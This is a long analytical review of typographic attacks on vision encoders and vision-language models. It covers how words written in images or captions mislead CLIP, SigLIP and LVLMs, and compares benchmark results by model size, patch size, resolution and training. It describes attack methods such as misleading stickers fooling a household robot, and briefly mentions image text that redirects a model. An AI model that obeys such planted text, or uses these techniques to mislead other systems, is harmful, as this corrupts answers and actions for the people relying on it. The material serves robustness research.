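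Larger patches also force the network to compress more. A 32-pixel colour patch contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which ViT-B/32 must reduce to a vector of 768 before its first layer. A 14-pixel patch contains 588 numbers, which ViT-L/14 maps to a vector of 1,024. The smaller encoder may therefore lose fine strokes at the start, and no later layer can recover them. So a comparison between these two encoders can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of finer detail.

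ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 make a fairer comparison because they have nearly the same number of parameters. ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, did better on SVHN with each of the three training datasets that Cherti and colleagues compared. The gain was 20 points with OpenAI's data, 8 with LAION-2B and 4 with the smaller LAION-400M. ViT-B/16 does about four times as much computation per image, which may account for some of the gain.

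Raising the resolution has a similar effect to shrinking the patches. At 384 pixels, the 60-pixel word becomes about 103 pixels wide and spans more than seven 14-pixel patches. The table shows how the higher resolution affected the average reading score in Fan and colleagues' tests.

| Encoder | 224 pixels | 378 or 384 pixels | 518 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 39.5 | 53.5 | not tested |
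| SigLIP 2, 400 million parameters | 42.1 | 58.4 | not tested |
| DINOv2 on web pictures, 7 billion parameters | 39.4 | 50.4 | 55.1 |
| Original DINOv2, ViT-g | 21.4 | 20.8 | 21.2 |

For the first three encoders, higher resolution added 11 to 16 points, more than the 8 points that the caption-free encoders gained from seven times as many parameters. Longer training can't explain this, because Tschannen and colleagues switched to the higher resolution only for the last 5% of SigLIP 2's training, and Fan and colleagues adapted their encoder with only about 41 million samples on top of eight billion. The language model received 576 vectors at every resolution, so the improvement came from the encoder's more detailed input.

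*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) isolates the effect of detail more directly by varying it without changing the model's weights. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, each image token (a vector passed to the language model) covers 32 by 32 pixels of a page, so a page with fewer tokens has lower resolution. A probe on the vision encoder identified characters with 82% accuracy when the page took up 3,796 tokens, 40% at 1,024 and 22% at 400. At 144 tokens, accuracy was 11%, barely above the 9% expected from guessing.

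More visual detail helps an encoder read text only if the encoder has learned to use it. The original DINOv2 encoder, which was trained without captions on a curated set of pictures, read no better at 518 pixels than at 224. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) found a similar result in small language models that process images without a separate vision encoder. In a version with 16-pixel patches, seeing the image improved performance on digits in text images by only 0.4 points, compared with 26.4 points when a frozen, pretrained vision encoder was used.

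## Are larger contrastive encoders more easily misled by text?

Parameter count alone poorly predicts how easily written text misleads an encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 contrastive encoders on SCAM, their collection of photographed sticky notes. Misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points, but they found "no noticeable correlation" between this drop and an encoder's size. However, the encoders also differ in training data, training length and patch size. Comparisons that hold more of these factors fixed show that longer training and smaller patches usually make an encoder more vulnerable. Adding parameters has a smaller and less consistent effect, and the largest encoders are often less vulnerable than the next size down.

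### What the overall result hides

Encoders of the same size can differ widely in how easily text misleads them. The survey includes 14 standard ViT-B/16 encoders, whose image networks have the same architecture. Their accuracy on SCAM ranges from 39.7% to 91.8%, depending on what data they trained on and for how long. This spread would make a moderate effect of size hard to see in a plot of all 99 encoders. Westerhoff and colleagues base their conclusion on such a plot and report no correlation coefficient in the text.

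The average drop also includes 13 encoders, out of 99, that had hardly any training, having processed at most 128 million image-caption pairs. All 13 are ViT-B/32s, and on average they did slightly better with the attack word than without it. Excluding them raises the average drop to about 30 points. At the other extreme, OpenAI's nine encoders, which include both small and large models, have drops of 36 to 67 points.

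Westerhoff and colleagues publish the accuracy of every encoder on SCAM and on two older sets of photographed attacks, RTA-100 and PAINT. Grouping those figures by training data and architecture allows closer comparisons. They did not make most of these comparisons themselves, and nobody trained the encoders to be compared this way.

SCAM has 1,162 photographs and RTA-100 has 1,000, so a gap of less than about 4 points between two encoders' scores could be due to chance. PAINT has only 110, so even a 10-point gap there is weak evidence. The survey also covers only one training run of each encoder, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would vary between runs.

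### Longer training

The comparison in the survey that comes closest to isolating the effect of longer training is between two ViT-g/14 encoders trained on LAION-2B, one on about 12 billion samples and the other on 34 billion. With longer training, accuracy on SCAM fell from 69.3% to 61.9%, while accuracy on the clean photographs stayed at 99%. Accuracy also fell from 54.7% to 50.1% on RTA-100 and from 59.1% to 54.6% on PAINT. The longer run used batches about twice as large, which may have contributed to these drops.

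A pair of ViT-B/16 encoders trained on DataComp's filtered data shows a larger change. Going from 1.28 billion to 13 billion samples lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 68.4% on SCAM, from 76.6% to 66.8% on RTA-100, and from 71.8% to 62.7% on PAINT. The data also changed, because DataComp selected the longer run's pairs from a pool ten times as large.

The encoders trained on CommonPool, the unfiltered pool behind DataComp, cover a much wider range of training lengths. The table gives accuracy in percent for the four trained on it without filtering.

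| Samples seen | Encoder | Clean photographs | SCAM | RTA-100 | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | ViT-B/32 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 70.9 |
| 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 99.5 | 74.7 | 65.8 | 56.4 |

The two encoders with the least training lose almost no accuracy when the attack word appears, presumably because they can barely recognise written words. With more training, accuracy on attacked photographs first rises, as the encoders get better at recognising objects, and then falls, as the attack word starts to affect their predictions. Someone who tested only the first two encoders would conclude that scale makes models more robust.

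The architecture changes along this series, so the last step combines ten times as much training with a larger encoder and slightly smaller patches. The DataComp encoders help separate these effects. Training the same ViT-B/16 for longer lowered accuracy on SCAM by about 12 points, and replacing it with a ViT-L/14 trained for the same length lowered it by another 8. Making both changes lowered accuracy on all three test sets with each of the four kinds of data for which the survey has both encoders: unfiltered, filtered by CLIP score, filtered by LAION's method, and DataComp's own selection.

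LAION's two datasets are an exception. Encoders trained on LAION-400M saw about 13 billion samples, and those trained on LAION-2B saw 32 to 34 billion. Compared with its LAION-400M counterpart, the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/32 scored 11 points higher on SCAM, ViT-B/16 scored about the same, and ViT-L/14 scored 4 points lower. The datasets differ in more than size, so longer training may not be what made the ViT-B/32 more robust, but the results show that a change of data can outweigh the effect of training length.

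### Larger encoders trained on the same data

The next table compares encoders of different sizes within each dataset. Each cell gives percent accuracy on SCAM, then on RTA-100. CLIPA, in the last row, saves computation by giving the encoder far fewer patches per image during most of training.

| Training data | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | g/14 | bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp | 79.3 / 76.3 | 68.4 / 66.8 | 60.4 / 56.0 | – | – | – |
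| LAION-2B | 74.7 / 66.0 | 69.2 / 64.2 | 62.5 / 56.4 | 63.0 / 55.6 | 61.9 / 50.1 | 70.9 / 58.5 |
| LAION-400M | 63.5 / 57.4 | 68.9 / 61.9 | 66.8 / 59.9 | – | – | – |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0 / 77.1 | 58.7 / 57.1 | 57.7 / 54.3 | – | – | – |
| MetaCLIP, full dataset | 79.9 / 75.3 | 60.8 / 59.2 | 63.1 / 52.6 | 62.3 / 55.6 | – | 68.0 / 58.3 |
| OpenAI | 60.8 / 51.4 | 39.7 / 37.6 | 40.1 / 36.9 | – | – | – |
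| DataComp with CLIPA | – | – | 72.6 / 66.8 | 64.7 / 57.3 | – | 68.0 / 63.2 |

The DataComp row is the best evidence that larger encoders are more easily misled. Accuracy falls from the smallest encoder to the largest by 19 points on SCAM, about 20 on RTA-100, and 19 on PAINT (from 69.1% to 50.0%). Accuracy also falls with size among the LAION-2B encoders, up to ViT-L/14.

But both patch size and parameter count change across these rows. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, the patches become half as wide, while the number of parameters barely changes. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, the number of parameters in the image encoder grows to about three and a half times as many, while the patches become only 2 pixels narrower.

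On average over the six datasets with all three encoders, the first step lowers accuracy by about 12 points on SCAM and 9 on both RTA-100 and PAINT. The second lowers it by about 5 points on RTA-100 and 3 on both SCAM and PAINT. Much of the apparent effect of model size therefore comes from the finer detail in the input. This fits the finding that ViT-B/16 also reads house numbers better than ViT-B/32.

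Having more parameters probably makes an encoder slightly easier to mislead. ViT-L/14 is less accurate than ViT-B/16 on RTA-100 with all six training datasets. On SCAM, it is less accurate with four of them, and only the gaps for DataComp and LAION-2B are clearly too large to be due to chance. It does slightly better than ViT-B/16 on SCAM with the other two, OpenAI's data and the full MetaCLIP dataset.

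The training method also affects how easily text misleads an encoder. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp with CLIPA scores 12 points higher on SCAM and 11 points higher on RTA-100 than one trained on DataComp with standard training. CLIPA trains on images with few patches, which makes writing hard to make out, so the encoder may have had less opportunity to learn from it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

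### The largest encoders

ViT-bigG/14 has roughly three times as many parameters as ViT-H/14 but is less easily misled by text. I compared the two on three test sets, using the LAION-2B encoders, the MetaCLIP encoders, and the CLIPA encoders at both 224 and 336 pixels. BigG is more accurate in all twelve comparisons, by 3 to 8 points on SCAM, 0 to 6 on RTA-100 and 5 to 12 on PAINT. The comparisons reuse the same photographs, so they aren't independent, but an accident in one training run can't explain them all.

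Liu and colleagues also found that bigG is less easily misled than ViT-H/14. When the LAION-2B encoders had to choose from a long list of candidates, bigG chose the written word 2 to 10 points less often than ViT-H/14 on each of four image sets. These were RTA-100, PAINT, the Materzyńska set and a new set called IN-100-Text, for which an image-editing model added wrong class names to ImageNet pictures in seven realistic styles.

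The table compares how well the same encoders read words with how easily text misleads them. Word recognition is the share of words that each encoder identified from a short list, which Hufe and colleagues measured before they switched off any attention heads. The last column averages Liu and colleagues' four rates. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean a more vulnerable encoder.

| Encoder, trained on LAION-2B | Word recognition (%) | Typographic drop on SCAM | Chose the written word (%) |
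|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.5 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.8 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 63.5 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 65.1 | 37.1 | 40.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 74.8 | 28.5 | 38.4 |

Reading text better doesn't necessarily make an encoder easier to mislead. The three middle encoders read better than ViT-B/16 and are more vulnerable to misleading text, but bigG reads best of the five, by 9 points, and has the smallest drop on SCAM.

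How robust bigG looks depends on the test. On RTA-100 with a long list of candidates, it names the object correctly more often than ViT-B/16, but it also chooses the written word slightly more often. It scores higher because it makes fewer other mistakes, which account for 6.5% of its answers and 12.9% of ViT-B/16's. When the only options are the object and the word, ViT-B/16 is correct more often on RTA-100, at 64.2% compared with 58.5% for bigG. bigG is clearly more robust than ViT-H/14, but whether it is more robust than ViT-B/16 depends on the photographs.

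The survey can't explain the improvement. bigG recognizes objects better, which may give the right label a larger margin over the other labels, so the word has to move the vector further to change the result. The LAION-2B version also trained on somewhat more samples than ViT-H/14, in batches about twice as large.

### Patch size and resolution

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude from the LAION-2B encoders that smaller patches generally make an encoder more susceptible to misleading text. However, bigG has 14-pixel patches and is the second least susceptible, after ViT-B/32. The ranking also can't separate the effect of patch size from that of model size, because every encoder with 14-pixel patches is larger than the two with 16- or 32-pixel patches.

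Comparing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 is a better test, and it supports the conclusion for five of the six training datasets. The exception is LAION-400M, where ViT-B/16 scores 5 points higher than ViT-B/32 on SCAM and 11 points higher on PAINT. The ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M also recognises objects in the clean photographs somewhat less accurately (96.6% compared with 98.7%), but that gap is too small to explain the reversal.

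Raising the image resolution doesn't consistently have the same effect as shrinking the patches, so finer detail doesn't always make encoders more vulnerable. Going from 224 to 336 pixels lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on SCAM from 40.1% to 33.9%, but raised it on RTA-100 from 36.9% to 39.9%. Among the CLIPA encoders, the same change lowered accuracy on SCAM by about 4 points for ViT-H/14 and bigG, but raised it by 2 for ViT-L/14.

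The effect of resolution is less clear than one might expect, since higher resolution usually improves reading considerably. One possible reason is that sharper images also show the object in more detail, which could offset the stronger influence of the word. Another is that developers often raise the resolution only near the end of training, whereas an encoder with small patches learns from finer detail throughout.

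### SigLIP

The SigLIP encoders are the clearest evidence that capable encoders aren't always easily misled. All eleven SigLIP encoders trained on WebLI, Google's private collection of web images, score above 80% on SCAM. Higher resolution doesn't make them worse. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 81.4% at 224 pixels, 81.0% at 256, 84.2% at 384 and 85.7% at 512. The SCAM photographs are 512 pixels wide, so the 512-pixel encoder receives them at full resolution.

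Size has no clear effect on these encoders' accuracy either. At 256 pixels, the large model is more accurate than the base model on SCAM (86.5% against 81.0%) and almost equally accurate on RTA-100. At 384 pixels, the large model scores 3 points higher on SCAM but 5 points lower on RTA-100 and 8 points lower on PAINT.

SigLIP read better than the CLIP encoders at the same resolution in Fan and colleagues' tests, so poor reading can't explain its robustness. The cause could be its yes-or-no training loss, its training data (WebLI) or both. These are hard to separate because no other encoder in the survey trained on WebLI. The two multilingual versions of SigLIP are the most robust of all, at 89.7% and 88.9%. Training on captions in other languages may weaken the link between English words and objects, but the survey doesn't test that.

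Westerhoff and colleagues also compare SigLIP and CLIP encoders from NLLB-CLIP, a family of multilingual models. The larger encoder is more vulnerable with both types, scoring slightly lower on SCAM than the smaller one with SigLIP (73.9% against 77.7%) and much lower with CLIP (61.4% against 76.7%). The SigLIP versions average 75.8% and the CLIP versions 69.0%, but each average covers only two encoders, and most of the gap comes from the larger pair.

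### Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Westerhoff and colleagues report that OpenAI's CLIP vision transformers are more robust than its CLIP ResNets, which are convolutional networks. The four transformers average 43.6% on SCAM, and the five ResNets average 35.8%. Most of that difference comes from one transformer, ViT-B/32, which scores 60.8%. Without it, the transformers average 37.9%, about 2 points above the ResNets.

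Results on the other test sets are mixed. Without ViT-B/32, the transformers lead by about 5 points on RTA-100 but trail by about 3 on PAINT. The large patches of ViT-B/32 may therefore explain more of the original result than the difference in architecture.

The ResNets also show no steady change with size. From the smallest to the largest, they score 36.6%, 40.1%, 32.9%, 37.1% and 32.0% on SCAM. On PAINT, the two largest do best. ConvNeXt, a newer kind of convolutional network, shows a similar pattern when trained on LAION-2B. Its base, large and extra-extra-large versions score 66.8%, 67.2% and 64.9% on SCAM. The larger versions also trained for longer, so the largest version's slightly lower score may not be due to its size.

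### Studies that compare sizes directly

The claim that larger encoders are more vulnerable predates SCAM. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP's vision transformers on pictures with wrong labels written on them, then tested them on the 110 photographs now known as PAINT. They observed that larger models were more susceptible to these typographic attacks but also easier to repair.

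Westerhoff and colleagues' results on the same photographs support only part of that observation. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gets 52.7% of them right, ViT-L/14 gets 40.0%, and ViT-B/16 gets 33.6%. ViT-B/32 uses the least computation and is the most robust, but ViT-L/14 gets seven more photographs right than the smaller ViT-B/16. Ilharco and colleagues may have used a different list of candidates, which could change the order.

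Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, compared a base and a large version of CLIP on 500 ImageNet pictures, each printed with a randomly chosen wrong class name. They first used plain phrases such as "an image of a cat", then added phrases that also mentioned the writing, such as "an image of a cat with a word dog written on top of it". The added phrases improved results by 30% for the base model and 58% for the large one.

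If those figures are percentage points, the large model can't have scored above 42% with the plain phrases. It may have gained more because the attack had misled it more, or because it is better at matching a phrase that describes both an object and a word. Either way, the picture's vector must still have contained information about the object, since only the phrases changed.

The choice of attack word could also affect a comparison of sizes. *Less is More* (2023) describes a version of ImageNet in which each picture carries the name of the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confuses with the right one. If that encoder never confuses the class with another, the picture carries the class name with the most similar text vector. SCAM uses words unrelated to the objects. The right class probably has a narrower lead over a similar class than over an unrelated word, so a weaker influence from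 the text would be enough to change the answer. The ImageNet test may also be unfairly hard for encoders that make the same mistakes as ViT-B/16, so its results by size needn't match SCAM's.

### Which version of the claim holds up?

For CLIP-style training, the evidence indicates that once an encoder has learned to recognise objects well, further training and smaller patches tend to increase the influence of written words. More parameters probably add to this a little, up to about the size of ViT-L/14, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that larger encoders are easier to mislead.

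Even that narrower claim is only a tendency, with exceptions, and it is little help in predicting which of two encoders will be less easily misled by text. At 224 pixels, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 40.1% on SCAM, while SigLIP's slightly larger model scores 84.1%. This 44-point gap is more than twice the drop from the smallest to the largest DataComp encoder.

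## What changes when the encoder feeds a language model?

A contrastive encoder reduces a picture to a single vector before any question is asked. A large vision-language model (LVLM) passes the encoder's output to a language model together with the question, so it can read the note beside the clock and still answer "clock". On SCAM's photographs, the strongest models of 2024 and 2025 usually named the object correctly, while smaller ones often gave the written word instead. Robustness didn't rise steadily with size, though. In 2026, false captions on videos still misled models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

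### From patches to an answer

LLaVA, an open family of LVLMs, is a simple example of how a picture reaches the language model. LLaVA 1.5 uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder, which cuts a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. LLaVA leaves out the class token and keeps the patch vectors. A small network converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, and produces its answer piece by piece.

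For each piece of the answer, the language model's attention heads compute how much weight to give every earlier position in the sequence, whether patch or word. The weight on position *j* is

$$\text{weight}_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *k*ⱼ is a vector computed from position *j*, *q* is a vector computed from the current position, and *d* is the length of both. After the first few layers, *q* contains information about the question. The model can therefore put more weight on the patches with writing when asked "What does the note say?" and more on the clock when asked "What is next to the note?"

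An encoder can also use the question if the question reaches it early enough. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. On ImageNet pictures with the name of another class written on them, the instruction determined whether the vector represented the word or the object. So an LVLM's advantage may come more from having the question than from the language model itself.

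Some machines still act directly on similarity scores. In *Not What You Asked For*, a simulated household robot had to find a requested object, pick it up and put it somewhere else. The researchers added a frozen CLIP classifier to the robot's object detector and placed stickers naming the requested object around the rooms. If CLIP gave a high enough score to a part of the scene containing a sticker, the wrong label went into the robot's 3D map and stayed there after the sticker was out of view. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of the 59 episodes, out of 1,199, where the researchers could clearly attribute a failure to the stickers, and the robot often delivered the wrong object. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 78%. The researchers didn't test an LVLM in the same role.

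### Which text sways the answer?

A model that has the question may still use it poorly. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Read or Ignore?* with RIO-Bench, which has 3,166 photographs, each with one question about an object and one about text. Each question comes with the original photograph and with versions that have a misleading word added. In the multiple-choice version of the object questions, the added word is one of the three wrong options. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three kinds of attack word, and the drop in percentage points.

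| Model | Object question, clean | Object question, attacked | Typographic drop | Text question, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM, 2 billion parameters | 92.1 | 51.3 | 40.8 | 72.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7 billion | 93.5 | 73.7 | 19.8 | 49.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13 billion | 92.5 | 68.3 | 24.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 96.9 | 65.9 | 31.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 96.1 | 72.4 | 23.7 | 84.0 |
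| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 95.5 | 59.2 | 36.3 | 65.5 |

The smaller LLaVA reads worst and has the smallest drop. But Qwen3-VL reads about as well as Qwen2.5-VL and loses 7 points less, so reading ability alone doesn't determine how much the added word matters. The two LLaVA models are the only pair that differs mainly in size. The larger one reads better and is misled slightly more often on this test, but when Waseda and colleagues asked the models to name the objects freely, its score fell by 14 points and the smaller one's by 21.

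Added words lowered accuracy more when they named something similar to the object. Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.5% of the object questions correctly when the added word was only distantly related to the object, but 58.0% when the word named something closely related.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) examined what makes a word effective. On 600 pictures, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 88.9% accuracy without the attack and 57.1% with it. Changing how the attack text looked, for example by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing what the text said, or removing it, raised accuracy to 86.6%.

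They then replaced the attack text in 1,810 pictures with text that was or wasn't relevant to the question, and that did or didn't fit the picture. When the text was relevant to the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if it also fitted the picture. When it was irrelevant to the question, its fit with the picture made little difference, and accuracy came close to that on clean pictures. These models therefore seem to disregard text that has nothing to do with the question, but they are much worse at disregarding relevant text that is false. (Text in a picture can also act as an instruction that redirects the model, which is a different problem from a wrong label.)

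In SCAM, the question given to LVLMs includes the word on the note as a possible answer, which makes even an unrelated word such as "taxi" relevant. The note might mislead a model less often if the task were only to describe the scene.

### SCAM results by size

Westerhoff and colleagues tested LVLMs from 2024 and 2025 on SCAM. The table shows accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage points. Guessing would score 50%.

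| Model | Parameters | Clean photographs | SCAM | Typographic drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7 billion | 97.5 | 58.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 13 billion | 98.9 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 97.2 | 58.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 90 billion | 98.9 | 71.0 | 27.9 |
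| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 99.4 | 84.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | undisclosed | 99.3 | 91.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 99.5 | 96.8 | 2.7 |

In both families with three sizes, the largest model is by far the most robust, but the middle one is no better than the smallest. For LLaVA, the two smaller models differ by only five photographs, and on RTA-100 the 13-billion-parameter model does 5 points better than the 7-billion one. Gemma's dip looks real, because the 12-billion-parameter model trails the 4-billion one by 6 points on SCAM, 10 on RTA-100 and 5 on PAINT, although it recognises objects in the clean photographs slightly better. A test of only these two Gemma models would have suggested that larger LVLMs are easier to mislead.

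Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can make up for a vulnerable encoder. LLaVA's jump from 58% to 85% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the 13-billion-parameter version uses a language model called Vicuna, while the 34-billion-parameter version uses Yi. Another LLaVA model, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scores only 39.5%, which is 19 points below the 7-billion-parameter model. All of these models have the same encoder. A different language model and different training can therefore change the result at nearly the same size by almost as much as the step from 13 to 34 billion parameters.

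The Gemma comparison is cleaner because all three models belong to one generation of one family, but it has only three data points. Size is a poor guide to robustness across families. Llama 3.2 Vision has more than twice as many parameters as the largest LLaVA and does 14 points worse. GPT-4o mini is less robust than GPT-4o and presumably smaller, which fits the general pattern, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of either.

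Better reading can't explain much of LLaVA's gain. Its TextVQA score rises from 66.9% to 69.3% between the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions, while its accuracy on SCAM rises by 27 points. The smaller model must already have been able to read most of the notes, because it chose the written word so often.

### Do LVLMs inherit the encoder's weakness?

Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the smaller models are vulnerable because they rely on a weak encoder, particularly OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which scores only 34% on SCAM by itself. LLaVA does use that encoder, but the guess is wrong for Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder with about 400 million parameters. Google adapted this encoder to visual questions and used the same version in all three model sizes. Comparable SigLIP encoders score 84% to 86% on SCAM by themselves, while the two smaller Gemma models score 52%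 to 58%, so these models are very unlikely to have inherited their weakness from the encoder.

The encoder-swap experiment supports the same conclusion. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5 with a ViT-L/14 trained with CLIPA in place of OpenAI's encoder, keeping the language model, training data and procedure the same. If LVLMs simply inherited the encoder's weakness, the new version should have been much harder to mislead.

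| | OpenAI's encoder | CLIPA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone, SCAM (%) | 33.9 | 74.8 |
| LLaVA 1.5, clean photographs (%) | 97.2 | 89.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5, SCAM (%) | 54.7 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5, typographic drop | 42.5 | 44.2 |

The drop was about the same with either encoder. Adding the language model raised accuracy on SCAM by 21 points with the vulnerable encoder and lowered it by 29 points with the robust one. This is probably because the encoder's own score depends on the single vector it produces for the whole picture, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors, where a word can still be legible even if it has little influence on the single vector. Consistent with this, the two versions of LLaVA read almost equally well, scoring 31.9% and 31.6% on OCRBench.

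The experiment is small, and Westerhoff and colleagues call it preliminary. They trained a single model with the new encoder, without tuning the settings for it, and compared it with the original LLaVA. The CLIPA version got one in ten clean photographs wrong, which is poor for a choice between two unrelated things, so LLaVA may not have learned to use this encoder properly. Westerhoff and colleagues also cite Malik and colleagues (2025), who made LLaVA more robust by giving it an encoder trained to withstand deliberately altered images. Changing the encoder can therefore make an LVLM more robust, but an encoder's score on SCAM doesn't predict how an LVLM built on it will do.

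Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned an LVLM's encoder, its language model or both on 16,000 examples that mixed attacked object questions with attacked text questions. Fine-tuning only the language model raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the attacked object questions from 65.9% to 98.5%, the same as fine-tuning both. Fine-tuning only the encoder lowered it to 62.3%. In LLaVA 1.5, fine-tuning the encoder raised object accuracy from 73.7% to 83.8% but made reading worse, while fine-tuning the language model raised object accuracy to 97.8%.

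The unchanged encoder must therefore have supplied enough information to identify the object, and the language model had failed to use it. But the 98.5% figure is probably inflated. After training on both parts, Qwen2.5-VL scored 99.2% with the most misleading words and 98.0% with no added word, which suggests that it learned a shortcut. The added word was always one of the wrong options, so the model may have learned to rule out any option it could read in the picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because its answers also improved when there were no options to choose from.

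### Strong evidence or a preference for text?

A similar conflict can arise when the misleading text is in the prompt instead of the picture. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture with a passage that contradicted it, and most tended to follow the passage. They called this "blind faith in text". It was stronger in open models than in proprietary ones, even when the two did equally well on ordinary visual questions. Claude Sonnet was the most robust.

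A model may follow the text because it gives text too much weight, or because the text is simply clearer than the picture. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these two explanations. They asked four models, with about 3 to 9 billion parameters, questions to which a passage and a picture supported different answers. They measured each model's preference between the two answers given only the question, given the question and the passage, and given the question and the picture. From these they predicted its preference when it had everything:

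$$s = \beta_T\,e_T + \beta_V\,e_V + \pi_0$$

Here *s* is the log odds of the text's answer, and π₀ is the same quantity when the model has only the question. The passage alone changes the log odds by *e*ₜ and the picture alone changes them by *e*ᵥ, so *e*ᵥ is usually negative. The weights β are fixed for each model and dataset. A model that combined independent evidence correctly would have both weights equal to 1.

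A model can follow the text even when it gives the picture more weight. Suppose the model has no initial preference, and the passage alone shifts the log-odds of the text's answer by 4 while the picture alone shifts them by −2. If the model gives the passage a weight of 0.6 and the picture a weight of 1, the log-odds are 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, which is a probability of 60% for the text's answer.

Barua and colleagues found roughly this in some cases. On clean inputs, the evidence from the passage was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from the picture. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of vision, but Qwen3.5 still favoured the text on photographs of real-world scenes. On scanned documents, where the picture contains precise details, it favoured the picture until a mild blur obscured those details. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation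 in the models' preferences, including for combinations of blurred pictures and garbled text that the researchers hadn't used to fit the weights.

Barua and colleagues didn't test whether the formula holds when both cues reach the language model through the same encoder, as a written word and the object beside it do. If it does, a sticky note reading "taxi" could mislead the model, because a legible word is clear evidence for "taxi" while the clock beside it may be small or partly hidden. A larger model could then be easier or harder to mislead, depending on whether its reading or its object recognition improved more.

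### Newer models and two layers of text

The models in the SCAM test are now one or more generations old. Three studies from 2026 cover newer models, but none includes Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) tested only reading, using 300 images in which two texts of the same length overlap. Thin, sharp outlines form one text, and soft shading forms the other. Ten people read the outlined text correctly in 99.7% of images and the shaded text in 96.3%. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text in 80% to 100% of images but the shaded text in at most 1%. Telling the models that there were two texts and how to look for the second made almost no difference.

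When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared, and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of images. At the higher resolution, the sharper outlined text on top had kept the models from reading it. People and models don't necessarily see the same words in a picture, so a person checking images for typographic attacks could miss text that a model reads, or worry about text that it doesn't.

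### False captions on videos

The other two studies tested whether models follow text that contradicts a video. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 5,063 multiple-choice questions about what happens in 2,811 videos, taken from existing datasets where possible and newly written for the other videos. Each question comes with three versions of the video, which have no added caption, a true caption or a caption with one fact wrong. Eleven models averaged 90.1% accuracy without a caption, 98.5% with a true one and 51.9% with a false one. Of the answers that were correct without a caption, 42.8% switched to the false caption's answer and only 0.6% to another wrong answer.

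Several of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text or image, so the table lists total and active parameters separately. The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that changed to the false caption's answer.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Accuracy without caption (%) | Accuracy with false caption (%) | Switched (%) |
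|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 91.3 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 9 billion | 89.1 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 10 billion | 92.8 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 93.1 | 50.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 92.5 | 51.4 | 44.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 4 billion | 78.6 | 38.2 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 31 billion | 83.9 | 47.3 | 44.9 |
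| Gemini 3.5 Flash | undisclosed | undisclosed | 92.5 | 68.1 | 26.5 |
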